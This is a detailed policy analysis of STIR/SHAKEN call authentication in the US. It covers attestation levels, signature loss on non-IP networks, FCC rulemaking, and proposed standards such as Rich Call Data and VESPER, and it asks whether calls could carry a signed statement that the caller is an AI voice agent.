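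Some providers have closed this gap by taking the customer's word. Lingo Telecom, which carried the robocalls imitating President Biden's voice, gave them an A although the caller had no right to the number shown. According to the FCC, Lingo relied only on its customer's certification that the customer was associated with the numbers it used. The FCC has proposed that such a general certification not be enough for an A. It would accept a number that the provider itself assigned and, at least when the customer is another phone company, a delegate certificate from the company that assigned the number. It also asked whether to accept an agreement that lists the specific numbers.

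The other gap comes from resale, because the originating provider may know only the reseller, as in the clinic's case. An A requires the provider to identify "the customer", which ATIS's 2020 report interprets as the provider's direct customer, who may not be the person or business behind the call.

The report also describes "value-added service providers", which may place calls from an automated system on behalf of their clients. Companies that sell AI voice agents fit that description. If the originating provider assigned the numbers to such a company, the provider may give an A without considering whether the company's clients have any right to them. In some other arrangements, the company should assure the provider that it can trace each client and that only authorised clients will use each number. An investigator then needs the company's cooperation to reach the client.

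So the clinic's call could properly carry an A attestation from a provider that has no knowledge of the clinic. The FCC wants to narrow this gap by requiring the provider that directly serves the caller to decide the attestation level, even if that provider has no network of its own. Both gaps can affect the same call, for instance when the clinic shows its old number on calls placed through a software firm that buys its phone service from a reseller.

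### An honest machine can earn an A

Suppose the clinic avoids both gaps by buying its number and phone service directly from the originating provider, which has verified the clinic's identity. When the AI voice agent calls a patient, the provider puts the call on the network, can identify its customer and knows that the number belongs to that customer, so the call qualifies for an A-level attestation. The provider would sign the same kind of token, with the same grade, if the receptionist made the call.

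A receptionist who calls through a provider that did not assign the clinic's number may get a B attestation while an AI voice agent at another business gets an A, because the level depends on how each business bought its phone service.

A STIR/SHAKEN signature cannot prove that the agent made a spoken disclosure, because the provider signs the token while setting up the call, before the phone rings.

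The sales firm would get an A attestation as easily as the clinic, and so would a fraudster who passed the provider's identity checks and rented a number. *Comments of the Joint IP Network-to-Network Task Force* (2026), from the engineers who developed the SHAKEN standard, states that the attestation level does not convey intent, reputation or the likelihood that a call is illegal.

The IP-NNI Task Force was responding to an FCC proposal that would change what the levels mean. A provider could give a call an A or B attestation only if it also complied with the FCC's rules on knowing its customers and the companies that send it calls. The FCC expects this to make providers check who their customers are before vouching for them. The Task Force replies that parts of those rules, such as the duty to cut off companies that send illegal calls, have nothing to do with identifying anyone. It wants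 the FCC to enforce those parts separately and keep the attestation level as a statement about the customer and the number.

The FCC is right that a provider has to check its customer before it can identify one. But the Task Force has the better argument about the rest, because a single letter that mixed identity, number rights and good conduct would be hard to interpret. The same objection would apply to a rule that denied an A to callers who don't disclose AI. The FCC has also proposed requiring providers to base attestation levels only on the official criteria, which would seem to prevent a provider from adopting such a rule on its own.

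### A provider who has to answer

The signature is more useful after the call. Suppose a customer records the sales firm's undisclosed AI call and complains. If the signature reached the customer's phone company intact, the certificate identifies the provider that signed the call, so an investigator can contact that provider directly instead of asking each company along the route where it got the call. The provider cannot easily deny its involvement, since only a holder of its secret key could have produced the signature. If the provider chose its origin codes well, it can also use the code in the token to find where in its network the call began.

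By signing a call with an A or B attestation, the provider also claims that it can identify its customer. When STI-GA pursues a complaint, it asks the provider what documents or other information law enforcement could use to identify that customer. For the sales firm, this could be a contract with the firm's name and address. If the customer is a reseller, the investigator has to ask the reseller the same question. With a C attestation, the provider claims much less, and investigators may be able to trace the call only to the gateway where it entered the country.

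## How often does the signature arrive, and how often is it wrong?

In the most detailed public sample, slightly more than half of US calls arrive with a signature. Some of these signed calls carry an A attestation that they did not qualify for. Both problems would affect a signed statement about AI, because it would travel in the same call set-up messages and depend on the same phone companies.

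### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication and robocall-prevention software, has published monthly statistics since April 2021. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* reports that 54.8% of calls were signed on arrival, the highest share the company has seen. Calls with an A attestation made up 33.8% of the total, those with a B 5.7% and those with a C 8.0%. These add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the remaining 7.3 percentage points.

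The share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38.0% in September 2025, then recovered to 43.5% in November and 44.4% in December. TransNexus described participation as rising strongly in the same month that the share reached an 18-month low, so the number of companies taking part does not explain the fall.

The sample consists of calls that hundreds of TransNexus customers received from other phone companies. It therefore excludes calls that begin and end on one company's network, and it probably underrepresents the largest national carriers.

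Transaction Network Services (TNS) sells robocall analytics to carriers and bases its figures on the traffic it analyses for them. It found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. TNS (2024) had already reported 85% for the largest carriers in 2023, so their signing rate seems to have stopped rising.

Both companies sell products that phone companies might buy to fix the problem, so their findings warrant some caution. But the gap TNS found is too wide to be just a result of how it presented its data. The signature will probably arrive if the clinic and its patient both use large carriers, and probably won't if both use small rural ones.

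### What an A tells you about a robocall

TransNexus also reports the share of calls at each attestation level that were robocalls. In August 2026, 3.2% of all calls and 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls. Out of 100,000 calls, that makes 3,200 robocalls. About 541 of them were among the 33,800 calls with an A, so about 17% of all robocalls (541 / 3,200) had an A. The table's figures for the other levels come from the same arithmetic, except the last row, which comes from subtraction.

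| Attestation on arrival | Share of all calls | Robocall rate | Share of all robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 16.9% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| No signature, or level not given | 52.5% | 3.5% | 56.8% |

A call with an A attestation is half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. A call with a C attestation is more likely to be a robocall than one with no known attestation.

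The FCC's May 2026 notice gives a much higher figure, quoting Numeracle as saying that 48% of illegal calls have an A. The two figures measure different things, since some robocalls are legal and humans make some illegal calls. Numeracle's figure is also from October 2025 or earlier, when the worst offenders were giving an A to more of their calls.

The choice of denominator could explain much of the rest. More than half the robocalls in the table have no known attestation level, so counting only signed calls would raise A's share. TransNexus's own denominator is also unclear, because it gives the 3.2% as a rate among all calls but under the heading "Signed robocalls by attestation level". If the rate covers only signed calls, about 31% of signed robocalls had an A. The FCC does not describe the sample behind the 48%.

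Neither figure is an error rate, because an illegal call from the caller's own number can deserve an A.

### Attestations that are wrong

Proving that an A attestation is wrong requires proving that the caller had no right to the number. The American Bankers Association and other trade groups looked at 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. According to the FCC, more than half had an A or a B. Every A was wrong, but a B could be right, since it claims only that the provider knows its customer. The published figure combines the two levels, so it can't be used to work out how many attestations were wrong.

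TNS has clearer evidence from the first half of 2025, based on calls that displayed invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. Certain top-tier carriers gave an A attestation to around 8% of these calls, and other carriers gave one to 57%. STI-GA lists an A on an invalid number as an example of improper attestation, so these cases are hard to dispute.

The 57% figure is the share of invalid-number calls that got an A, not the share of A attestations that are wrong. Suppose a small carrier sends 1,000 calls, of which 10 show invalid numbers, and gives an A to six of those and to 600 of the rest. It has given an A to 60% of the invalid-number calls, but only about 1% of its A attestations (6 of 606) are wrong by this test. The true error rate would be higher, because a caller can also misuse a valid number, but it can't be calculated from the figures in the notice.

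The FCC calls vague criteria the "primary cause" of the errors, but a paragraph later it says the "main driver" is the presence of bad providers. TNS's figures fit the second explanation better. Both groups of carriers work under the same vague criteria, so vagueness alone cannot explain why one group did seven times worse, although carelessness might account for part of the gap.

ZipDX, a conference-calling company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that some providers give calls too high an attestation level to make them look trustworthy, while others give too low a level to attract less scrutiny.

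The identity of the signing company may be more useful than the attestation letter it chose. TransNexus tracks the ten authorised providers with the highest percentage of robocalls among their signed calls. In August 2026 these providers gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, down from 88.1% in December 2025. An A from one of them deserves less trust than an A from a provider with a clean record. TransNexus advises phone companies to take the signer's reputation into account, which they can do even when the attestation is wrong, as long as the signature arrives.

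### Where signatures get lost

Some calls that arrive unsigned were never signed, and others lost their signatures on the way. In its April 2025 proposal on older networks, the FCC said that as many as 57.2% of calls that may have been signed reach their destination unsigned. That number is 100% minus the 42.8% of calls that TransNexus found signed at the time, so it counts every call that arrives unsigned as one that may have lost its signature.

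ZipDX offers a rough way to separate the two. In about 65% of tracebacks, in which investigators follow a suspect call back to its source, the originating provider had signed the call. The FCC infers that the other 35% were never signed. Investigators trace calls that look illegal, so ordinary calls may well be signed more often.

Non-IP networks are the main known cause of signatures being lost in transit. A call loses its signature if any link on its route is non-IP, and that link can lie between two companies whose own customers all have internet-based service. Non-IP networks can therefore cause more loss than their small share of retail lines suggests. In June 2024, the United States had 18 million traditional switched lines out of 471 million retail voice connections, or less than 4%, though the FCC put their share of home landlines at 25.5%.

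A call is therefore more likely to lose its signature on a longer route. If each link has a 90% chance of carrying the signature, independently of the others, a call that crosses five links has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping it. Large carriers often connect to each other directly, which may explain part of their lead in TNS's figures.

A call can also arrive with a different signature from the one it started with. Under current rules, the first intermediate provider must sign a call that it receives unsigned from the originating provider, and it can give only a C. For example, the clinic's provider may sign a call with an A, but a non-IP link removes that signature and a later company adds its own. The patient's phone company then sees a C from a business that has never dealt with the clinic. The call still counts as signed in the coverage statistics.

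Some in the industry suspect that part of the loss is deliberate. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scam calls are sent over non-IP links to remove their signatures. TransNexus partly blames non-IP routing for the fall in coverage up to September 2025, and argues that providers who choose such routes could claim to comply with the rules while escaping accountability.

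Neither gives a figure for how much of this routing is deliberate, and a provider may use an old route simply because it is the cheapest. In May 2026, the FCC proposed banning providers from intentionally sending a call over a network that can't carry the signature when they could use one that can. It has also asked what evidence would prove intent and whether to drop the intent requirement. When it proposed the ban, the FCC suggested that the problem might be getting worse, but its data ended in September 2025, and coverage has since risen by almost 17 percentage points.

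### Getting signatures across the old network

Replacing every non-IP link would solve the problem, but some carriers have been slow to pay for it. In the meantime, ATIS has developed three ways to get the signature past such links. The FCC's 2025 proposal would require providers to either move their networks to IP or adopt at least one approved method by a set date.

| Method | How the information travels | What the companies must agree on | FCC's view in 2025 |
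|---|---|---|---|
| In-band | Some of it goes with the call in the older signalling | Each pair of directly connected companies needs an agreement to trust the other's information | Ready to use |
| Out-of-band, several databases | The full token goes to an online database, and databases share their records | Companies can use different databases | Ready to use |
| Out-of-band, agreed database | The full token goes to an online database | Each pair of directly connected companies must choose the same database | Developed; asked whether it is available and effective |

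The choice is a trade-off between privacy and reach. Adei and colleagues' objection that databases copy call records to one another nationwide applies to the method with several databases. The agreed-database method, published in December 2024, avoids that copying, but the chain breaks unless every company on the route with a non-IP connection uses it. The other two methods can work together, with one company using in-band signalling and the next using a database. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* confirms that the FCC proposed to accept only those two outright.

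In July 2026 ATIS announced another standard, on "STI-CPS Discovery", which means finding the right database (STI-CPS) for a particular call. A phone company can't use a token if it doesn't know which database holds it. The new standard still had to be implemented in the network, and the database method itself had already been a standard for five years.

Most of the large trade groups opposed the 2025 proposal. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, reports that CTIA, which represents wireless carriers, and the Competitive Carriers Association warned that the proposal could divert money from upgrading networks to IP. USTelecom doubted that the methods were ready and argued that IP solutions were safer and cheaper.

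They have a point, because equipment that carries signatures over an old link is wasted once the link is replaced. The argument would be stronger if the upgrade had a deadline. The Cloud Communications Alliance and others had asked the FCC to consult on one, but the FCC declined to do so in that proceeding. As of August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still showed the old rule, which lets an intermediate provider with a non-IP network comply by joining a working group on the problem.

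### The FCC's plan for stricter attestation

The FCC's May 2026 notice proposes adding the definitions of A, B and C to federal rules, which currently require providers to follow the industry standard that contains those definitions. A provider would then break an explicit rule by willfully giving a call a higher or lower level than it deserved. Selling better attestations would also break a rule, for example if a provider told the clinic that its calls would get an A only if it bought an extra service. The FCC asked for evidence that such sales happen.

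These rules would add to the proposals on proof of number rights and on who decides the level. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists another proposal, which would require a provider to notify the FCC and STI-GA when it reasonably believes that a different provider is breaking the authentication rules. The package would also raise fines.

The most forceful proposal would require a company to block any unsigned call that another company hands it in SIP if the call displays a North American number. Emergency and other public safety calls would be exempt, as would calls that a gateway provider receives from abroad. Calls arriving over a non-IP link would not be blocked either, but an intermediate provider would have to sign them before passing them on in SIP. The FCC reasons that under these rules there would be no legitimate reason for a SIP call to be unsigned.

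In an August reply, the Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), which represents internet phone companies, supported writing the attestation levels into the rules. It opposed broad blocking until the whole industry has moved to IP, because it fears that lawful calls from older networks would be lost. That somewhat misreads the proposal, which exempts calls received directly from those networks, but lawful calls could still be lost further along the route. If an intermediate provider received the clinic's call over an old link and failed to sign it, the next company would have to block the call. The coalition makes a stronger case for a quick way to restore wrongly blocked calls.

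The coalition also wants companies that serve callers directly to be able to sign with their own certificates, even if they own no network. It argues that these companies are best placed to judge a call because they assign the numbers and can see the calling patterns. If a company sells AI voice agents as a hosted phone service, the certificate would name that company instead of its wholesale carrier, which would bring an investigator one step closer to the clinic or sales firm using the agent.

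STI-GA objects mainly to the FCC's plan for it to gather evidence about providers, investigate without waiting for a formal complaint and refuse applicants who seem unlikely to follow the rules. In its *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026), the board replies that it was set up to apply objective rules on who gets a certificate. Its members work for phone companies, and it warns that letting them judge competitors subjectively would raise antitrust problems. It also points out that the FCC itself accepts every filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database without checking it first.

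The antitrust concern is serious, and it supports giving the harder judgments to a public body. STI-GA's claim that the system "has been a success" is less convincing. The board credits signatures with making tracebacks faster, which is a fair measure of success for one of its purposes. But the person answering the phone needs a signature to arrive with the call, and nearly half of the calls in TransNexus's sample have none.

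According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’* (2026), 49 attorneys general asked the FCC in September to make phone companies collect verified information about the providers that send them calls and cut off those that break the law. The Voice on the Net Coalition would prefer to focus on the worst offenders. It cites ZipDX's finding that 45 carriers, about 0.4% of the companies in the database, were the source of 90% of the problematic calls it analysed. This is a good argument for targeted enforcement, but targeting those carriers would do little about wrong attestations by others.

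The FCC also asked whether, once attestations became reliable, it should forbid companies from blocking calls with an A attestation or labelling them as spam. Such a rule would help the clinic, whose calls can be mislabelled. Based on TransNexus's August figures, it would also have protected about one robocall in six.

### An AI flag on the same route

Suppose AI voice agents make 20% of calls and all put a signed flag in their call set-up messages, and that these flags arrive as often as signatures do now. The formula from the first section then gives the chance that a call without a flag is from an AI.

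| Route | Flags that arrive | Chance that an unflagged call is from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Between the largest carriers (TNS, 2025) | 85% | 3.6% |
| Average call (TransNexus, August 2026) | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Between smaller carriers (TNS, 2025) | 17.5% | 17.1% |

On calls between smaller carriers, the called person could learn almost nothing from a missing flag, even though every caller in this example obeys the rule. On the average route, 45 of every 100 calls from an honest clinic would arrive without the flag and look like violations. An authority could not fairly punish a caller for a missing flag unless it also checked what the originating provider had sent.

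These figures may overstate how often a flag would arrive, because they include signatures added by intermediate providers. Such a provider could sign the phone number it received, but it couldn't know that a flag had been lost. The FCC's proposals on blocking and re-signing could therefore bring signature coverage close to 100% while many flags were still lost. The database methods would deliver flags more reliably because they preserve the original token. According to an ATIS report that the FCC cites, the agreed-database version should carry future additions to the token without changes to the standard. The in-band method carries only some of the token's contents, so it might omit a flag.

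A flag could also be wrong, and the error would be harder to find than a wrong A. Anyone with access to the numbering records can show that a provider gave an A to an invalid number, but no comparable record exists of which voices are synthetic. A provider asked to sign a statement that its customer does not use AI would usually have to take the customer's word for it, as Lingo Telecom did with the numbers on the fake Biden calls.

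## Could a call carry a signed statement that the caller is an AI?

A call could carry a signed statement that the caller is an AI, but no published standard or draft appears to define a field for one. The closest is Rich Call Data, a standard from July 2025 that lets a call carry a signed name, logo and reason for calling. An AI flag could be sent the same way. Like the name and logo, it would be a claim made before the conversation starts, so its value would depend on who signs it and what the signer stands to lose if it is false.

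### What Rich Call Data contains

To get the name for a caller ID display, the terminating provider often looks up the number in a caller name (CNAM) database and shows whatever name it finds there. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) cites complaints that these databases are inaccurate and that even some lawful callers put misleading names in them so that more people will answer.

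Rich Call Data carries the caller's name in the call itself, inside a signed token called a PASSporT. *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension for Rich Call Data* (Wendt and Peterson, 2025) defines it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains SIP.

| Field | What it holds | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| nam | Display name | Riverside Clinic |
| apn | A different number that the caller may show | The clinic's main line |
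| icn | Link to a picture | The clinic's logo |
| jcd | Electronic business card | Address, website, job title |
| jcl | Link to a business card, in place of jcd | – |
| crn | Reason for the call | Appointment reminder |
| rcdi | Fingerprints of the content, including linked files | A code computed from the logo |

The logo usually sits on a web server, so if the signature covered only the link, someone could swap the picture without being detected. The signer therefore adds a fingerprint of the file. If the downloaded picture doesn't match, the phone company must treat the picture as unverified, but it can still rely on the name in the token.

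The originating provider can add these fields to the token it already signs for STIR/SHAKEN. A business can also sign for itself if it has a certificate for its numbers. An outside company, such as a name-lookup service, can supply a separate token in which it identifies itself. That token describes the phone number, not the particular call, and the receiving side must ignore it unless another valid signature shows that the number isn't spoofed. A company that kept a list of numbers used by AI voice agents could use such a token to report that a number is on the list, but the token couldn't establish who was speaking on a given call.

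### From the signature to the screen

Some handsets cannot check a PASSporT, so the terminating provider may have to do it for them. Under Wendt and Peterson's companion standard, *SIP Call-Info Parameters for Rich Call Data* (2025), the provider copies the information into another SIP header, "Call-Info", and adds a parameter, "verified", with the value "true". The handset can then show the name, logo and reason while it rings. It has to rely on its provider's check because the copied information no longer has the caller's signature.

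Neither standard prescribes what the screen should look like. The FCC notes that some handsets may show a green checkmark for a number with an A attestation. A phone maker could similarly choose to display an AI flag as a robot icon or a line of small print, or not display it at all.

If a provider's software doesn't support Rich Call Data, it ignores the extra fields and checks the rest of the token as usual. A new AI flag would not break these older systems, but people who depend on them would not see it. That may be true of many people for some time, since in October 2025 the FCC described the old CNAM databases as the only widespread source of caller names.

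### No field for an AI caller

Wendt and Peterson set up a public registry for Rich Call Data fields, and the first five rows of the table list its initial entries. None of these fields concerns AI, nor do the other two. A clinic could write "AI assistant" in the reason for the call, or under "role" on its business card. A patient could read that if her phone displayed it, but software could not reliably recognise a free-text label that might be in any language.

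Two drafts from 2026 have "AI" in their titles, but neither proposes a way to disclose that a caller is an AI. Serafini (2026), in *Problem Statement for an AI-Session-ID in SIP*, wants a code that lets the computers behind an AI voice service match their records of one conversation, even when the call passes from AI to human and back. The code must not contain information about the user or the device, so it is not a disclosure, but it might help an investigator by linking call records to the AI system's logs. Bisht (2026), in *AI Preferences for Real-Time Protocol Bindings*, proposes a SIP header called AI-Pref that would state what AI systems may do with data from a call, such as train on it.

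An older draft, Schulzrinne (2019), is a closer precedent. It proposed labels for the nature of a call, so that people could recognise a doctor's reminder among calls from unknown numbers. The recipient's provider would be responsible for labelling the call correctly. That version expired in March 2020.

Adding a field to the registry requires only a published specification and an expert's confirmation that the field doesn't overlap with existing ones. Wendt and Peterson also advise keeping facts about the caller on the business card and facts about a particular call, such as the reason for calling, in a separate claim. An AI flag belongs with the facts about the call, since the clinic's receptionist and its AI voice agent may use the same number on the same day.

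Deciding what the flag should state is harder. A flag stating "the voice is synthetic" would be accurate for a person with a speech disability who types her side of the conversation, but it would reveal her disability to everyone she calls. A flag stating "no human is speaking" would not apply to a person who talks through a clone of someone else's voice.

### Certificates that restrict the signer

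An ordinary STIR/SHAKEN certificate identifies a phone company. A delegate certificate covers particular phone numbers, and the provider responsible for those numbers can have one issued to the customer who uses them. The clinic could then sign its own calls, whichever company carried them. The certificate would also prove that the clinic has the right to use its old number when it calls through a new provider.

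The certificate can also restrict what its holder may sign. These restrictions, called claim constraints, can limit a field to listed values, so a clinic approved as "Riverside Clinic" cannot sign a call as a bank. They can also require a field to be present. If the certificate lists permitted names but doesn't require a name, the clinic can leave the name out and still produce a valid token.

Wendt and Peterson recommend the second restriction for callers who always intend to give a reason for calling. If a standard AI flag existed, a certificate could require the flag in the same way. A token without it would then fail verification, and the receiving side would have to disregard everything in the token, including the name. This is the strongest tool in the existing standards against a missing statement, but it applies only to what the certificate's holder signs and cannot ensure that the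 statement is true.

### A phone number tied to a website

*VESPER* (Wendt and Śliwa, 2026) proposes a delegate certificate that ties a business's phone numbers to its web domain. The provider that allocated the numbers vouches for the business's right to use them, and the certification authority checks that right and the business's control of the domain before issuing the certificate. The certificate also goes into a public log, where domain owners can spot certificates that someone else has obtained for their domains. A patient's phone company could learn from one valid signature that whoever holds the clinic's number also controls the clinic's website.

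VESPER doesn't establish the legal identity of the business, which Wendt and Śliwa leave to the certification authority's policy. It also doesn't distinguish people from software. A business may let "individual users or automated agents" call under its certificate "without being identified" in it. For callers who want to identify the individual on the line, Wendt and Śliwa suggest Rich Call Data or other optional additions, but stating that the caller is an AI would still require the missing field.

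The signed token can reach the other side online instead of in the call's set-up messages, which could let it bypass a non-IP network. Wendt and Śliwa leave the delivery details to other specifications. VESPER is still a draft, and the July 2026 version expires in January 2027.

### A file of evidence for each caller

*Verifiable Voice Protocol* (Hardman, 2026) uses a "dossier" of signed credentials from different issuers instead of a single certificate. A business assembles the dossier before it makes any calls. The credentials cover its legal identity, its right to the number, its right to use the brand, and the permissions it has given to others. For each call, the calling system signs a token that links to the dossier. The patient's phone company checks the token, follows the link, checks the credentials and finds out whether any issuer has revoked one.

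Hardman distinguishes the accountable party, which has the right to the number, from the originating party, which runs the system that signs the call. If a software firm calls on the clinic's behalf, the firm signs the call, the clinic is accountable, and the dossier must contain the clinic's permission. The clinic can limit that permission to certain hours, places or purposes. For AI voice agents, this improves on STIR/SHAKEN, because an A attestation may identify only the software firm.

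The protocol also keeps a history of each party's keys, so an investigator with a copy of the token can work out months later whether it was valid at the time of the call.

Hardman mentions AI only as something that a business can authorise to handle its calls. His sample token links to a chatbot, but as one of the company's contact details. The token has an optional field for the purpose of the call, which the phone company can compare with the permission in the dossier. The token can also hold a free-text reason for the call, which Hardman discourages because nobody can verify it. The same objection would apply to "AI assistant" typed into that field.

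To adopt Hardman's tokens, phone companies would need new checking software, because he forbids the signature method that STIR/SHAKEN uses. They would also have to reuse the results of earlier checks, because a full check from scratch may take several seconds and he recommends that tokens expire after 15 seconds. The token travels in the same SIP header as a STIR/SHAKEN signature, so it would also get lost on non-IP links.

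### The Barcelona demonstration

Provenant, Hardman's employer, says its technology is the foundation of Open Verifiable Calling, a project of the mobile operators' trade body GSMA. Companies that GSMA calls vetting agents would confirm a business's legal identity and its right to a number, then issue signed credentials. GSMA's *Restoring Trust in Global Voice* describes the whole system as depending on these agents, but the article comes from Numeracle, which wants to be one. GSMA also plans to adapt the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies companies in financial markets.

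Provenant announced that a demonstration at the MWC trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026, with Microsoft taking part, would show a verified call crossing several carriers and national borders. GSMA's *Open Verifiable Calling* (2026) reports that the project showed a proof of concept for a fully verified call, but does not give the number of calls attempted or the number that failed. A demonstration on a prepared route shows that the parts can work together, but it is weak evidence about ordinary calls, whose routes change with price and availability.

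GSMA has since turned the project into a programme called Open Verifiable Communications, whose working group is still writing the specifications. At the launch, GSMA planned pilots with carriers and regulators for 2026, but its later update describes only the work on specifications. The launch announcement also promised that people would be able to find out who is calling and why, regardless of whether the call is "human or AI-assisted". This information would identify the company behind an AI voice agent without revealing that the agent is an AI.

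### Credentials for organisations and for software

ATIS has published a framework for issuing, checking and managing digital credentials for organisations that make calls. A Telecom Credential Governance Authority would oversee the credentials, which could feed into STIR/SHAKEN and Rich Call Data. ATIS describes the framework as a foundation for future standards. It would help a provider identify the organisation that is its customer, but it doesn't cover the software that organisation uses to talk.

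*SAIP* (Jovančević, 2026) gives software its own signed identity for web and email requests. Each request carries a name, the time, a one-time value and a signature. If the sender includes its own public key, a valid signature proves only that the sender has the matching secret key, and nobody vouches for the name. Alternatively, the server can look up the name in a registry. SAIP is voluntary, and Jovančević doesn't explain how to use it on a phone call.

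| Proposal | Who vouches | What the signature covers | International and non-IP routes | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Call Data | Originating provider, certificate holder or outside company | Name, logo, reason for calling | Needs SIP, and a signer that the receiving side trusts | Standard since July 2025 |
| VESPER | Provider that allocated the number, and certification authority | Phone numbers, in a token whose certificate names a domain | Online delivery possible, details left to other specifications | Draft |
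| Verifiable Voice Protocol | Issuers of the credentials in the dossier | Phone numbers and link to the dossier | Designed to cross borders; needs SIP | Draft |
| Open Verifiable Calling | Vetting agent | Identity, number rights, brand | Cross-border demonstration announced; non-IP route unclear | Proof of concept, specifications in progress |
| ATIS framework | Credential issuers under a governance authority | Identity and attributes of an organisation | Depends on the system that carries the credential | Framework for later standards |
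| SAIP | Nobody, or a registry | Name of the software and details of the request | Not designed for phone calls | Draft |

### Who answers for an AI agent

Chris Wendt, who co-wrote the Rich Call Data standards and VESPER, drew lessons for AI agents from this work at a March 2026 workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers*, Wendt (2026) argues that a certificate is meaningful only to the extent that its holder is accountable. If nobody can revoke it, "it is just a token". He wants every AI agent's credential to be traceable to a person or company that a court can reach, and to show both whose agent it is and what it may do.

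Wendt's employer, Somos, administers North American phone numbers and sells identity services, so it would benefit if others copied the telephone model. That model's record is also mixed. The STIR/SHAKEN board says it has never, on its own initiative, permanently cut off a company for improper attestations, and the power to revoke is of little use if nobody exercises it. But Wendt's main point holds for an AI flag, because the signer risks nothing by making a false one unless somebody can impose a penalty.

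Signed credentials are weakest on calls that cross borders. Wendt describes cross-border STIR/SHAKEN as a bilateral arrangement between the United States and Canada, and an ITU group is working on a wider system under common governance. Hardman's design avoids any central registry, since a phone company can fetch the evidence directly from another country and decide for itself which issuers to trust. But Hardman defines the accountable party by the rules of the number's national regulator, so his system also relies on that regulator to act. A French company's credentials might be easy to verify in Ohio, but an Ohio official would still need French help to penalise the company.

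### The FCC's proposal on names and foreign calls

The FCC's October 2025 proposal on call branding is the best guide to how a mandatory flag might work. Under the proposal, a terminating provider that shows a customer that a call has an A attestation would also have to send a verified caller name. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign Originated Calls* adds that originating providers would have to take "reasonable measures" to check the information they send.

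The proposal also includes a flag for calls from abroad. The gateway provider that brings such a call into the United States would mark it, intermediate providers would pass the mark on unaltered, and the terminating provider would show an indicator to the called person. The terminating provider would have to show the indicator even for an unmarked call if it had a reasonable basis to know that the call was foreign.

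This resembles an AI flag in form, but a gateway provider can see that a call reached it from a foreign company, while no phone company on the route can tell as readily whether a voice is synthetic. An AI flag would therefore have to start with the caller or the speech service. The rule for terminating providers would also be harder to copy, because having a "reasonable basis to know" that a voice is AI might require them to analyse the conversation.

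According to Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice*, the FCC left open whether to require Rich Call Data on all calls, what to do about non-IP networks, and how to handle originating providers that don't serve the caller directly. An AI flag would raise the same questions. Tying the name to an A attestation also limits how many calls can carry it, since only about a third of the calls in TransNexus's August sample arrived with that attestation.

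In its January 2026 comments, the National Consumer Law Center supported better caller names in principle but wanted the FCC to fix two problems first. Callers can rent numbers for a short time, which makes the caller ID technically accurate but misleading, and some providers knowingly send false attestations. The objection is sound, because a verified name next to a checkmark would make a fraudulent call more convincing if the provider that verified it was dishonest.

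The proposal would also require providers that use analytics to block calls to count foreign origin as a factor. If providers treated AI flags the same way, the clinic's flag would make its calls less likely to get through, and the sales firm would have one more reason not to flag its own calls.

The FCC has not moved quickly. Reply comments were due by February 3, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance* (2025). *Beyond the Banners* (Christensen, 2026) still described the plan as a proposal in June.

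### False, missing and borrowed statements

If the standards did include a field for "human" or "AI", the sales firm could sign "human" on calls made by its AI voice agent, and the checks would still succeed. Hardman lists 13 steps for verifying a caller, and none of them examines the audio. Wendt and Śliwa likewise warn that a valid signature doesn't establish that a call's content is legitimate.

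The false statement would still be useful evidence. If a customer had recorded the call and an investigator could show that the voice was synthetic, the firm could hardly claim that it had forgotten to disclose. A provider that had signed the statement itself could also lose its right to sign calls.

One argument for a field that every caller must fill in, rather than a flag that only AI callers send, is that a sales firm could leave out the flag and blame the network for losing it. A required field would make the firm either disclose the AI or sign a lie. The FCC's 2024 draft rule would similarly make callers state "whether" a voice is AI-generated. The drawback is that someone would have to sign "human" for hundreds of millions of ordinary phone users. Their providers don't know who or what is speaking on each call, so most of these signatures would be guesses.

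A certificate that requires the field would not guarantee disclosure either. Unless the law required businesses to have such a certificate, the sales firm could go without one and let its provider sign the call in the usual way. The field would also disappear if the whole token were lost in transit. Bisht partly addresses this problem for AI-Pref by requiring a gateway that removes the header to leave a note in another header explaining why. A similar note could show that the call had carried an AI flag, but it would presumably be lost too if the next link were non-IP.

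Callers can also borrow an identity by renting a number from an approved business, and their calls may then pass every check under that business's name. Under VESPER, many people and agents can share one certificate, so a statement in it that the holder "uses AI" would also cover a human receptionist's calls. Hardman's scheme handles this better because it ties each written permission to a particular calling system. It also leaves the number's owner accountable for what the borrower does, though this deters lending only if the owner has something to lose.

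A fraudster would find it harder to reuse a copied token than to create one using someone else's right to do so. Wendt and Peterson apply the usual checks on phone number and time to Rich Call Data, so an old token from the clinic would not work on a fraudster's call from another number.

### Voices that change, and machines that answer

A statement signed at call set-up describes the call as planned. If the sales firm's human caller hands over to an AI voice agent partway through, the statement "human" was accurate when the provider signed it but is wrong for the rest of the call. The firm could do this on every call, and each statement would still be accurate when signed.

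SIP allows the two sides to exchange further messages during a call, and Bisht's draft uses them to update AI preferences when circumstances change. An AI flag could in principle be updated the same way. But a call centre can switch from a person to software inside its own system without sending any message to the network, so the update would depend on the firm's honesty when disclosure could lose it a sale. The customer would also have to notice a change on the screen while holding the phone to her ear. A broader statement, such as "this call may involve AI", would stay true throughout, but she would learn little from it if every large company used it.

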